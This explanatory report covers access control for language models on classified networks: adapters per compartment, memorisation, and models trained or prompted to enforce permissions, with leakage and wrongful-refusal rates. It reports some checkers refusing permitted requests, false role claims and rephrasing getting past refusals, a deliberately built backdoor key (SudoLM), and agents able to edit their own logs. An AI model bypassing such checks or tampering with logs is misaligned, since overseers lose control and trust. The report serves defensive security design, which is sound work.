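The weights as a whole can still have a label, which combines the labels of all the training documents. A model trained on Top Secret reports from compartments A, B and C is therefore labelled (Top Secret, {A, B, C}). Someone with access to only A and B may not use it, even for a routine question about fuel. One NOFORN report in the training set also bars every British officer from using the model.

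Every answer needs the same label, because nobody can tell which documents shaped it. Marking source paragraphs separately does not help, since an answer the model learned from an unclassified paragraph is still labelled Top Secret with three compartments. The system also cannot list an answer's sources, so officials would not know which country to ask for permission before sharing it.

### How much a model remembers

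Companies face the same problem with their own files. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks to unauthorised users as a critical risk of fine-tuning a model (training it further) on sensitive internal data.

The size of the risk depends heavily on the method. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, on several public collections. One was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on ten subjects, and another came from Reuters news articles on four. After five passes through the data, the team counted how often the model's answer matched the correct one word for word:

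| What the team trained | SimpleQA, questions used in training | SimpleQA, new questions | Reuters, items used in training | Reuters, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, on all subjects | 68% | 20% | 78% | 16% |
| One adapter, on all subjects | 52% | 17% | 27% | 17% |
| One adapter per subject | 55% | 2% | 31% | 18% |

Much of the difference between old and new questions is memorisation. It was large for SimpleQA, which had about 4,000 training questions, and much smaller for adapters trained on the 46,000 Reuters items. A single adapter trained on 200,000 medical articles gave answers that overlapped with the correct text no more for those articles than for new ones. Training all the weights on the same articles produced heavy memorisation, with an overlap score of 0.71 for them and 0.07 for new ones.

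These tests used the training questions, so they do not show how often someone who had not seen those questions would come across the same facts by chance. The results are also averages, so an adapter that reproduces almost nothing from 200,000 reports could still have learned a name that must stay secret.

Fleshman and Van Durme tested memory by giving a model the first half of a document and measuring how well it predicted the rest. Their measure is perplexity:

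perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A perplexity of 1 means that it predicted every token with certainty. With Mistral 7B, a small published model, the adapter trained on the document scored 1.4. This corresponds to a typical probability of 1/1.4, or about 71%, for each correct token. After the researchers removed documents from the training set and retrained the adapter, the score on those documents was 15.4, or about 6%. Ten passes through the data had left the model able to continue many of these documents very closely.

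### One model per group, or one adapter per compartment

The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each group of people with the same access. A model then cannot reveal material its users are not allowed to see, because it was not trained on that material. *DOMBA*, a design for models trained on restricted data, notes that this can produce poor models because each is trained on little data.

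There can also be a great many groups. With 10 compartments, a person may or may not have access to each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Each compartment appears in half of them, so an operator who trained a model for every combination would train on each compartment's reports 512 times. If one compartment takes a day to train:

- one model per combination takes 10 × 512 = 5,120 days of computing;
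- one part per compartment takes 10 days.

In practice, the operator would train models only for the combinations of compartments that people hold. If nobody has access to more than three of the 10 compartments, there are at most 176 combinations, including the one with no compartments. Training that many models is possible if they are small, but still expensive, and every new compartment adds more combinations.

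The cheaper approach is to keep one shared base model and train a small adapter for each compartment. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base weights alone and adds a correction to them. For a grid of weights W and an input x, the model normally calculates Wx. With an adapter it calculates:

Wx + BAx

where B and A are two narrow grids that hold everything the adapter has learned. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), two adapters and the component that chooses between them added 0.79% to 1.34% to the size of the base model.

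When an analyst asks a question, the system looks up her compartments and switches on only the matching adapters. The answer takes their combined label. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Search at question time | One shared model trained on everything | One adapter per compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a permission check can block | A single passage | The whole model | A whole adapter |
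| Label of an answer | Combined from the passages used | Combined from the whole training set | Combined from the adapters used |
| Tracing a fact to its source | Usually possible | Not reliable | Only to the compartment |
| Moving a report to another compartment | Change its label | The model's label may rise for everyone | Retrain two adapters |
| Withdrawing a person's access | Takes effect at the next check | Means barring them from the model | Takes effect at the next check |

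Ten adapters are enough only if each report belongs to a single compartment. A report marked with both A and B is for people with access to both, so it cannot go into A's adapter, which people without access to B also use, or into B's. It needs a third adapter for reports with exactly that pair. If reports existed with every combination of compartments, the operator would again need up to 1,024 adapters. Sandhu's military example, with only 21 labels in use, suggests that the real number would be much lower. Some of those adapters would have very few reports to learn from.

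An adapter is also too coarse for many need-to-know rules. Search software can check whether an analyst's project permits access to each passage, but an adapter gives everyone allowed to use it access to everything it has learned.

### Combining adapters

The count of 10 adapters also assumes that they work together. Many analysts have access to several compartments, and their questions may need facts from more than one. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods:

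- **Activate** switches on all the user's adapters and averages their effects while the model runs.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights in advance into one new adapter for each group of users.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on all the documents that a group of users may read.

Activate needs the least preparation, but the adapters interfered with each other, and performance collapsed when more than two were active. Merge performed better with three or more but also got worse with each one added. Union worked best and kept working beyond four subjects. It again requires training for each combination, though only for those that users hold.

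Fleshman and Van Durme's results show how serious interference can be. They trained one adapter on each of 21 websites, which stood in for compartments, and used a selector to choose the adapters most relevant to a query. The table gives the perplexity for each base model, where lower is better. In the last column, the system barred the adapter trained on the document and used the best of the others:

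| Base model | Correct adapter | Selector's first choice | Average of its first two choices | Correct adapter barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

Blocking the correct adapter made predictions far worse, as intended. But for three of the four base models, averaging two adapters gave even worse predictions than blocking the correct one, so an analyst with access to two compartments could in effect lose the use of both. The researchers consider the averaged results reasonable except for Gemma, and note that mixtures have done better elsewhere on questions outside any one adapter's subject. However, the averaged results are poor for recalling particular documents.

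*AC-LoRA*, a 2025 system from the Chinese company Huawei, gives the more relevant adapters more weight. It stores an embedding of each training document along with the adapter that learned from it. Papernotes' *AC-LoRA*, a summary of the work, describes the steps:

1. The system excludes documents that the user may not read.
2. It finds the remaining documents closest in meaning to the question.
3. It averages the similarity scores for each adapter and drops adapters that score too low.
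4. It adds the outputs of the rest, weighted by their scores.

If adapter i has the score sᵢ, the model calculates:

Wx + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢx, where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

For two adapters with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The developers report that AC-LoRA matched or exceeded the best existing ways of mixing adapters in tests on two datasets. Papernotes adds that weighting by similarity did much better than equal weighting, and that the datasets were fairly small. The result is encouraging, but the tests compared AC-LoRA with other mixtures, which may all be worse than a single adapter trained on the combined documents.

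Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent interference between merged adapters. One theory was that adapters interfere when their changes to the weights point in similar directions. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a merging method based on this theory and found no consistent benefit over plain averaging. On SimpleQA, Llama with two merged adapters scored about 0.5% with either method. Scores that low leave little room for one method to beat the other, so the test is only weak evidence against the theory, and it doesn't show that merged adapters are useful.

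Even training one adapter per compartment can reduce accuracy. In tests by Jayaraman and colleagues, separate adapters gave far fewer exact answers to new SimpleQA questions than one adapter trained on all ten subjects. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of data used to train each adapter, and they found no loss on the larger Reuters collection. A big compartment with years of reports might therefore have enough data for a good adapter, but a small special access program probably would not.

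At present, an operator would gain most by training the model on material that every user of the network may read, such as doctrine and abbreviations, and using search to retrieve compartmented facts.

### Measuring separation

Jayaraman and colleagues propose a test in which an auditor poses as two users who have access to entirely different subjects, asks the model the same questions under each identity, and compares the responses. If the controls work, the model should do much better for the user who has access to the subject of the questions.

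Their utility gap index measures the difference in quality:

utility gap = average of |score with the correct adapter − score with another adapter|

With single adapters, the gap in exact answers on SimpleQA was about 0.50. The researchers treat a gap above 0.2 as enough to show that access control is working. With two merged adapters, Llama's gap fell below 0.2 on three of the four collections scored this way, even though the system had switched on only permitted adapters. The gap shrank because merging made the right answers worse. A small gap can therefore mean a leak, a bad adapter or two similar subjects, and an auditor cannot tell which from the number alone.

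The team prefers its domain distinguishability index. The auditor switches on one subject's adapter and takes documents from that subject's training data and from another subject's. A statistical test scores each document for signs that the model was trained on it. The index is the probability that a document from the active subject scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For single adapters on SimpleQA and the Reuters articles, the index was between 0.93 and 1.00, depending on the statistical test.

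Jayaraman and colleagues read a high value as strong separation. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same index. They took their above-chance value of about 0.65 to mean that their method "does not provide strong privacy guarantees". They describe the method as a way of organising adapters and do not claim strict isolation.

A high value shows that the intended adapter is on, which helps find wiring errors. It also shows that the adapter retains enough of its training documents for a test to detect them. This is acceptable if everyone who can use the adapter is allowed to read those documents.

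Neither reading shows whether a barred user can learn anything. A document used to train a switched-off adapter may seem much less familiar to the model than one used to train the active adapter, but still more familiar than one it has never seen. An auditor should switch off the restricted adapter and compare restricted documents with unseen ones on the same subject. If the test cannot distinguish them, the result should be close to 0.5. Even then, the finding depends on the quality of the test, as Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge about their own index.

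### Removing what a model has learned

Adapters make it practical to delete what a model learned from a particular document. If a report was misfiled, the operator discards the adapter trained on it and trains a new one without it. Fleshman and Van Durme estimate that this takes up to 80 times less computing than retraining on the whole collection. After retraining, perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8, depending on the base model.

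Retraining without a document removes its influence but does not always remove the facts it contains. If an operative's name appears in 12 reports and the operator deletes one, the new adapter can still learn the name from the other 11.

The operator also has to find every adapter that used the report. With Merge, any merged adapter made from the old one still contains what the old one learned from the report. With Union, the operator may have trained many adapters on the same report. If there were one adapter for each of the 176 combinations of up to three compartments, the 46 that include the report's compartment would need retraining. The operator also has to delete backups of the old weights.

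Moving reports between compartments is more disruptive when each compartment has its own adapter than in a search system, where software only has to update the labels. If security officers move reports from compartment A into a new compartment, the operator has to switch off A's adapter, which was trained on those reports, for anyone without access to the new compartment until a replacement trained without them is ready.

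Some assistants may also learn a user's preferences. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) keeps these in a separate set of files for each user, including a personal adapter. Training on a user's feedback changes only that user's files, so the operator can delete them when the user leaves without changing the shared model. But the personal adapter is trained while the shared model is running and reflects that model's contents. If the shared model includes an adapter for compartment A, the user's files also need A's label.

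### What the guarantee depends on

Jayaraman and colleagues prove that, in all three of their methods, every answer uses only the base model and adapters trained on subjects the user is allowed to see. The proof assumes that the system knows each user's permissions and that nobody can tamper with them. It covers which weights the system uses, but not whether those weights contain a secret, which depends on their training data.

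The training data must therefore be sorted correctly. If one in a thousand of 50,000 reports is mislabelled, an adapter learns from about 50 reports that do not belong in it. The proof still holds, but the adapter may give their contents to people who should not have them. Staff can fix a wrong label in a search index as soon as they notice it, but they have to retrain an adapter to correct it. Classified documents are often mislabelled, so an operator should check labels more carefully before training than before indexing.

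The base model must also be free of restricted material, because it serves every user. The published models that CamoGPT hosts meet this condition with respect to the Army's own files. An operator could later violate it by training the base model further on saved conversations, which contain passages from classified reports. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' design adds a shared adapter beneath the individual ones, and its contents must also be suitable for every user. An adapter for compartment B should not be trained on top of compartment A's adapter, because it may absorb some of A's material.

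The last condition is a trustworthy selector. Choosing adapters means checking permissions and judging relevance, and only the permission check has to be perfect. Fleshman and Van Durme's selector ranked the correct adapter first for only 69% to 81% of queries. Their system excludes forbidden adapters before the selector chooses, so a wrong choice gives the user a worse answer but doesn't expose another compartment.

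A relevance selector can leak information if it learns from restricted documents. For this reason, *SEQR* (2025) rules out training one on labelled data from several protected collections, and instead picks the adapter that reacts most strongly to the question. Fleshman and Van Durme's selector learns from labelled samples of every collection. AC-LoRA avoids that training but keeps embeddings of the documents, and someone with access to those embeddings might recover text from them. In either case, the selector's files need the combined security label of all the collections it was built from.

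*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* instead uses a key sent with the request to choose the adapter. The selector does not learn from the documents, and it chose correctly every time in tests on court records. A request with the wrong key goes to a protected adapter that is much less likely to reveal personal information. Classified material needs stronger protection, so a request with the wrong key should reach no adapter trained on restricted reports. The server should also check the user's current attributes and then attach the key, because a key that users hold could be lent or stolen.

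Even the existence of an adapter can be sensitive. AC-LoRA can tell a user that more relevant information exists outside her permissions. This is helpful in a company, but on a classified network it could confirm that a secret programme covers the port she asked about. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) found that an adapter can also reveal the general subject of its training data, though the study tested only one model, with 0.8 billion weights, and had wide margins of error. An operator should still store each adapter under the same label as the reports used to train it, and hide its name from people who are not allowed to use it.

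## Whether a model can enforce permissions itself

Search filters and separate adapters keep material away from the model when the user is not allowed to see it. Some researchers propose instead that one model read or learn everything and limit each answer to what the user is allowed to know. Suppose a port logistics analyst and a planner in compartment C both ask when a ship will sail. The model would use the same reports for both and give the analyst a less detailed answer.

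Having a model enforce permissions itself is attractive because permission can depend on what a sentence means. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) points out that many documents mix restricted and unrestricted facts. A model can also draw a conclusion that appears in none of its sources and therefore has no label. Published tests of the idea have used synthetic, corporate or public data, not classified reports.

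### Stating the role in the prompt

An operator can try to make an unmodified model enforce permissions. The application writes the user's role and the access rules into the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and comes before the user's question. It then relies on the model to follow the rules.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested whether models can enforce permissions when answering questions about databases. The model had to turn each question into a database query, or refuse if the query needed a table or column that the user's role could not read. Each of the 233 databases had four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that could read only a few harmless tables. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini granted 29% of the forbidden requests in the Spider collection and 24% in BIRD, which has longer rules and more complex databases.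 Mistral 7B, a smaller model, sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

Models differ greatly in how well they follow access rules written in a prompt. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the same rules for medical records into the prompts of two models of similar size. Llama 3.1 disclosed restricted information in 9% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 in 42%. An operator who changes vendors would therefore have to test the rules again with each new model.

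### Adding a separate check

Klisura and colleagues also split the work between two models. The first wrote the query without considering permissions, and the second checked it against the user's rules. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the share of forbidden requests granted fell to 14% on Spider and 5% on BIRD. The share of correct queries on Spider rose from 42% to 68%, probably because the first model no longer had to judge permissions.

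The checker also refused requests it should have allowed. On the databases with the longest rules, nearly half of its refusals were wrong. For the same test, the paper reports both 33% leakage and the refusal of 97.4% of forbidden requests, which cannot both be right. With Llama 3.1 or Mistral as the checker, the system refused most requests, permitted or not.

A database query names the tables and columns it needs, so an ordinary program can check permissions for it exactly. The researchers used such a program to produce the correct answers for their test. A language model is more useful for plain English questions that don't name a table or document.

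In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on questions of that kind in imaginary organisations with 20 roles. They trained six language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to read a role and a question and reply only "true" or "false". On average, these checkers granted 20% to 34% of forbidden requests and denied 2% to 12% of permitted ones.

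### Training the model to refuse

Fine-tuning can teach a single model to answer or refuse according to the user's role. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on database questions paired with roles and rules. The trained model granted 7% of forbidden requests on new questions from Spider, fewer than the two-model system. On BIRD, which was not in its training data, it granted 19% of forbidden requests and refused many permitted ones.

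Almheiri and colleagues also trained their six models to write full answers, pairing each training question with two roles that were allowed to ask it and two that were not. These models did worse than the "true or false" versions, granting 24% to 50% of forbidden requests and denying 5% to 23% of permitted ones.

The models usually refused people whose role did not exist in the organisation, but when someone with a real role asked for something outside its permissions, they refused only 50% to 76% of the time. The second case is much closer to an analyst on a Secret network who has a valid account but lacks need-to-know. In a separate test, one of the "true or false" checkers refused more than 99% of questions on topics forbidden to everyone. Teaching a model to avoid a subject entirely seems much easier than teaching it who may discuss that subject.

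Including roles changed ratings of answer quality by less than 1%. However, the study did not test adding or changing roles after training, which would happen every day on a classified network.

### Unlocking knowledge with a key

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a secret key, a string of ten random tokens, in the system prompt instead of a role. In training, the preferred response to a restricted question is a full answer if the key is present and a refusal if it is not. The method deliberately creates a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

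The team tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the restricted subject was medicine, the models answered fewer than 1% of forbidden questions and refused no permitted ones. A second test restricted facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 97% and 99%.

Those scores hide a serious weakness. The second test had about 4,000 permitted questions and only 400 forbidden ones, so a model that answered everything would have scored 95%. The published precision and recall imply these results:

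| Model | Forbidden questions answered, out of 400 | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | About 69 (17%) | 2.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | About 5 (1%) | 1.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | About 43 (11%) | 4.7% |

In another test, the models refused every restricted question that came with a wrong key, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

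SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so anyone who obtains the key can unlock everything. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrained and retested it with several permissions. Users who held the wrong permission got forbidden answers 79% to 100% of the time, without using any tricks. The comparison may be unfair to SudoLM, which was not designed for several permissions. The retrained models also did badly on many permitted questions.

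### Reasoning about permission first

Li and colleagues' own method puts permission labels in the model's input and trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers:

1. It names the permissions that the question, the retrieved passages and any tools require.
2. It states the user's permissions.
3. It compares the two and writes a decision.
4. It answers or refuses.

The team tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on five datasets, which had between 3 and 1,234 permission labels. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, users with the wrong permission succeeded at most 0.14% of the time without tricks, about one question in the test. Users with no permission at all succeeded more often against the smallest model, 6.5% of the time with plain questions and 9.1% when they demanded an unusual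 style of answer.

Authorised users sometimes got less accurate answers than with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points higher to 10.3 points lower, with the largest loss on a general knowledge test with 57 labels. The paper does not report how much of the lost accuracy came from wrongful refusals.

The researchers also inserted false statements into the model's reasoning for authorised users, such as a claim that their permissions did not match, and refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The model's answer therefore depends on its written reasoning. A false statement that the permissions did match might unlock restricted material, which would be a more dangerous error, but the published experiment describes only forced refusals.

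Most of this reasoning does not need a language model. Ordinary software can look up the user's permissions and compare two sets of labels without error. The model is useful mainly in the first step, when it works out which permission an unlabelled question requires. An operator could let the model propose a label for the question and leave the comparison to software. The application would also have to hide the model's reasoning from the user, because that reasoning could include the name of a secret compartment.

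### Steering the model's activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Two methods change the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a method that needs no training. The operator runs sample questions for each permission and averages the activations to get an "anchor" for that permission. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the activations are from her anchor. It answers normally if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. In between, it adjusts them:

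new h = h + α(c − h) − β Σ (cⱼ − h)

Here h is the activations, c is the user's anchor and each cⱼ is the anchor of a permission she lacks. The numbers α and β set how strongly the system pulls the activations towards her anchor and pushes them away from the others.

The team tested three models on synthetic questions from a company with five departments. The score for restricted terms in the answers was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were in the prompt. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31%. Answers took 10% to 25% longer. The team set the lower threshold to let 95% of authorised requests pass unchanged, so the system alters or refuses about 5% of them by design.

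Sun and colleagues developed PERMIT, which uses examples to find the few directions in which a model's activations vary with permission and then learn a small correction for each permission level. They tested it on data from a medical system with four roles and four levels of access. In one example, a user at the lowest level who asked for a patient's details received only a general statement. The second level added the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the third added her name, and the fourth gave almost everything.

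With the better version of PERMIT, Llama 3.1 leaked restricted information in none of its answers and Qwen 2.5 did so in 2.5%. When users tried to trick Llama into ignoring the rules, it leaked restricted information in 1.0% of answers. But the test counted a leak only if the answer contained text that matched a restricted field. It would miss an answer that described a patient as "in her mid-thirties" when her age, 35, was restricted.

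Both methods let the server select the permission without relying on anything the user types. They require access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator could use them with published models such as those in CamoGPT. The vendor would have to install them in a closed commercial model.

### Rewarding partial answers

Srivastav and colleagues train a model to give each user as much detail as their role allows. During training, a second model scores each answer for how well its detail suits the role and deducts points for restricted facts, including paraphrases and rounded numbers. They tested three models on synthetic company records with four roles and on adapted clinical notes with three roles.

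The trained models disclosed at least one restricted fact in 6% to 17% of answers about the company and 10% to 38% of answers about patients. On the same data, models with the rules in the prompt leaked in 43% to 58% of answers, and models with ordinary fine-tuning leaked in 51% to 65%. Stronger models with prompts alone still leaked more often than the trained models.

These averages include users with full access, to whom the model cannot leak anything. If the company questions were divided evenly among the four roles, the best average of 6.3% would mean an average of about 8.4% across the other three.

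### Comparing leakage with wrongful refusal

A leakage rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses every question leaks nothing. The table gives the range across the models and datasets in each study, measured without deliberate attacks.

| Method | Source | Roles or labels | Leakage | Permitted requests refused | Effect on ability or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
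| Role in the prompt | Klisura and colleagues | 4 roles per database | 24–29% of forbidden requests | About 7–41% | Not measured separately |
| Separate checker | Klisura and colleagues | 4 roles per database | 5–14% of forbidden requests | About 10–27% | More correct queries than with the role in the prompt |
| Fine-tuned refusals | Klisura and colleagues | 4 roles per database | 7–19% of forbidden requests | About 6–63% | More correct queries than with the role in the prompt |
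| Role-aware answers | Almheiri and colleagues | 20 roles | 24–50% of forbidden requests | 5–23% | Quality ratings changed by less than 1% |
| SudoLM | Liu and colleagues | 2 levels | 0–17% of forbidden requests | 0–5% | 0–4 points lower on a general knowledge test |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Li and colleagues | 3 labels in the leakage test | 0–6.5% of forbidden requests | Not reported | 1.5 points higher to 10.3 points lower accuracy |
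| Activation anchors | *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* | 5 departments | 0.5–0.9%, based on restricted terms | Not reported | 2 points better to 6 points worse at meeting permitted requests than with rules in the prompt |
| PERMIT, better version | Sun and colleagues | 4 roles, 4 levels | 0–2.5% of answers, matching text only | Not reported | F1 score 3 points higher to 2.5 points lower than with no rules |
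| Rewarded partial answers | Srivastav and colleagues | 3 or 4 roles | 6–38% of answers, including paraphrases | Not reported separately | 86–96% of responses correct |

In the first three rows, the prompt and checker results are for GPT-4o-mini, and the fine-tuning result is for Mistral 7B. Their refusal rates are estimated from the published precision and recall, assuming that half the test requests were forbidden, as in the team's training data.

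Rows from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because leak rates depend heavily on how researchers count leaks. The best of Srivastav and colleagues' models for clinical notes leaked something in 9.7% of answers, but only about 5% of those leaks were exact. A test that ignored paraphrases and approximations might have reported a rate of roughly 0.5%. PERMIT's low rate could therefore reflect a good method, a lenient count or both.

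Only SudoLM's developers tested their method on standard measures of general ability. The other studies mostly measured how well the model did its assigned task. Nearly all the models had 14 billion weights or fewer and were much weaker than those vendors now supply to the Department of Defense. Newer models may follow access rules better, but these studies cannot show by how much.

### The case for letting the model judge

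Aggregation is perhaps the best reason to involve a model, because a model might recognise when individually harmless facts are revealing in combination, even if nobody had written a rule for that combination.

Srivastav and colleagues also argue that perfect labelling is impractical when an organisation has millions of documents and access depends on context. The argument is weaker for classified reports than for company files, because classified reports already have portion marks. However, even correct marks do not cover new conclusions that a model draws.

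A single model would also need less computing power to run than separate models or an adapter for each compartment. PERMIT adds about 0.002% to the number of weights, and each training run took about two hours on one processor. To serve another user, the system only has to switch to a different small set of corrections.

The experiments do not yet support using a model to enforce compartments, the use that matters most for classified work. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* lists combining information across permissions as a likely point of failure. Srivastav and colleagues tested only nested roles, in which each senior role could see everything junior roles could, but compartments are not nested in this way.

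### Why a low leakage rate is not a rule

Even a very low leakage rate can produce many leaks on a large system. If each of CamoGPT's 75,000 users asked one question a week that touched on material they were not permitted to see, a rate of 0.14% would mean about 105 leaks a week, even if none of them were trying to get around the rules.

Someone who was trying could rephrase a question many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

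chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need fewer. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that filters and refusals placed around a model change which answers users see but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so good behaviour in tests does not show that the knowledge is gone.

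A user's permissions also need protection from false claims and tampering. In tests by Almheiri and colleagues, false claims such as "I'm authorized as CEO" got past one checker about 30% of the time. Training on similar claims reduced this to 13%. The team also corrupted the role text, for example by changing "1.2" to "01.02". The models that wrote full answers refused these invalid roles only 40% to 67% of the time. Ordinary software could reject any role that was not on its list.

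*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes moving the permission from the text to the arrangement of the model's weights. Users could not then imitate it in a question, but the operator would still have to keep the key secret and connect it to the right person.

These methods also conflict with the Bell-LaPadula rules, under which an answer based on a report from compartment C keeps C's label even if it appears to omit everything sensitive. To show that answer to an analyst without access to C, the operator would have to make the model a trusted exception to the rules, like a guard between networks, without proof that the model removes what it should.

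A rule enforced outside the model can fail too, usually because of a wrong label, an outdated attribute or a faulty program. But if the rule withholds a report from the model, no wording of the question can make the model reveal it. Staff can also trace an error to its cause and correct it for every later request. A measured leakage rate applies only to the model, rules and questions tested, and a new model or compartment can change it.

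### A second check on permitted material

These methods are safest when used after the ordinary access checks. Software would first select only passages the user may read, and the model would write its answer from those. A model-based check could then look for problems the labels had missed, such as an intelligence source's name in a wrongly marked paragraph or a revealing combination of facts. It could withhold an answer or send it to a reviewer, but never give the user access to more material. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend using PERMIT to supplement existing access controls, not replace them.

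With this arrangement, if the check misses a problem, the user gets the same answer she would have received without it. The main drawback is therefore wrongful refusals. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions a day and 100 of the answers contain something that the labels missed. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the rest would stop 90 bad answers and 4,995 good ones, so more than 98% of the answers sent to reviewers would be harmless.

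An operator could reduce the burden by checking only answers that draw on many reports or that a user wants to export. The operator should also run the check for a while without blocking anything, to see how many legitimate answers it would have stopped.

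## Identity and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can call tools that change records and send messages as well as read files. A faulty permission check that would let a chatbot reveal a report to the wrong person could also let an agent alter the report or email it. The software that controls access to each tool therefore has to verify which agent is calling, on whose behalf and for what task.

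### Why borrowed identities fail

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it log in as somebody else. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their own credentials as a common pattern. Each kind of borrowed identity causes its own problems:

| Identity the agent borrows | What goes wrong |
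|---|---|
| The user's | The log does not show whether the analyst or her agent opened a file. The agent also has all her permissions, including those unrelated to the task. |
| The developer's | The agent may reach data that its users should not see, and it stops working when the developer leaves and security staff close the account. |
| The model's | Many agents can run on one model, so an agent that only summarises reports would have the same permissions as one that changes fuel orders. |

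An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than its user, and security staff can shut it down without locking the user out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, recommends that developers give every agent its own keys or certificates.

The model is better treated as one attribute of the agent. An operator that changes model vendors can keep the agent's name and purpose but should test the agent again.

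### One task from registration to log

Suppose the port logistics analyst asks an agent why fuel deliveries are late. A well-designed system would handle the task like this:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, the logistics office registers it. The entry names an accountable owner and lists the agent's purpose, model, tools and permitted document sets.
2. When the agent's program starts, an identity service checks that it is the registered program and issues a short-lived credential.
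3. The analyst logs in and describes the task. An authorisation server gives the agent a token that lets it act for her on that task only.
4. Each time the agent calls a tool, an enforcement point checks the user, the agent, the task and the requested action.
5. The token expires when the task ends or its time runs out.
6. The system logs the whole chain, from the analyst through each agent to each document and decision.

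The Five Eyes guidance recommends refusing any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal an agent that is still running after its project has ended. When an agent's owner changes jobs, the agent needs a new owner or should stop running.

Rechecking access matters more for agents than for people because agents work faster. At one call a second, an agent with a one-hour token could make up to 3,600 calls after a security officer withdraws the analyst's access, unless the system checks each call.

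The enforcement point should write the log, because an agent that can edit its own log could delete evidence of a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs.

### Identifying the running program

An analyst can carry a token and remember a PIN, but a program has to keep any password in a file or in memory, where someone may be able to copy it. According to NIST, such secrets are often left unprotected in settings files and logs.

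Workload identity avoids storing a permanent secret by identifying a program from facts about how it is running. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list both as candidates for identifying agents. The process is roughly this:

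1. An administrator registers a name for the program and the facts that identify it, such as its server, its system account and a digital fingerprint of its code.
2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE service on the same server for an identity. It does not present a password.
3. The service gets the facts about the program from the operating system and compares them with the registration.
4. If they match, the program receives a private key and a signed certificate. SPIRE replaces both before they expire, often within an hour.

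The agent then proves its identity to the document store by signing with its private key, much as the analyst's smart token does. The store proves its identity the same way, so the agent does not send a question about a port to an impostor.

A matching fingerprint shows that the program's code is unmodified. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights, its standing instructions and its list of tools, which may be in separate files. An operator should fingerprint those files too, so that nobody can change the instructions without a new registration. This is harder with a commercial model on the vendor's servers, where the operator may have only a version number to identify the model.

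Spruce Systems (2026), an identity software company, suggested in comments to NIST that operators assign the identity and permitted capabilities to the environment in which an agent runs. That would suit agents that exist for only a few minutes, because the environment can enforce the limits on each one.

### Delegating authority for one task

SPIFFE identifies the agent but gives it no authority from the analyst. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person authorise one program to use another on her behalf without giving away her password. An authorisation server issues an access token, a piece of data that the document store can verify. For the fuel task, the token might contain:

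- the user: the port logistics analyst;
- the agent acting for her: the fuel agent;
- the only service that may accept it: the logistics document store;
- the permitted actions: reading fuel orders and port schedules;
- the expiry time: 15 minutes after issue.

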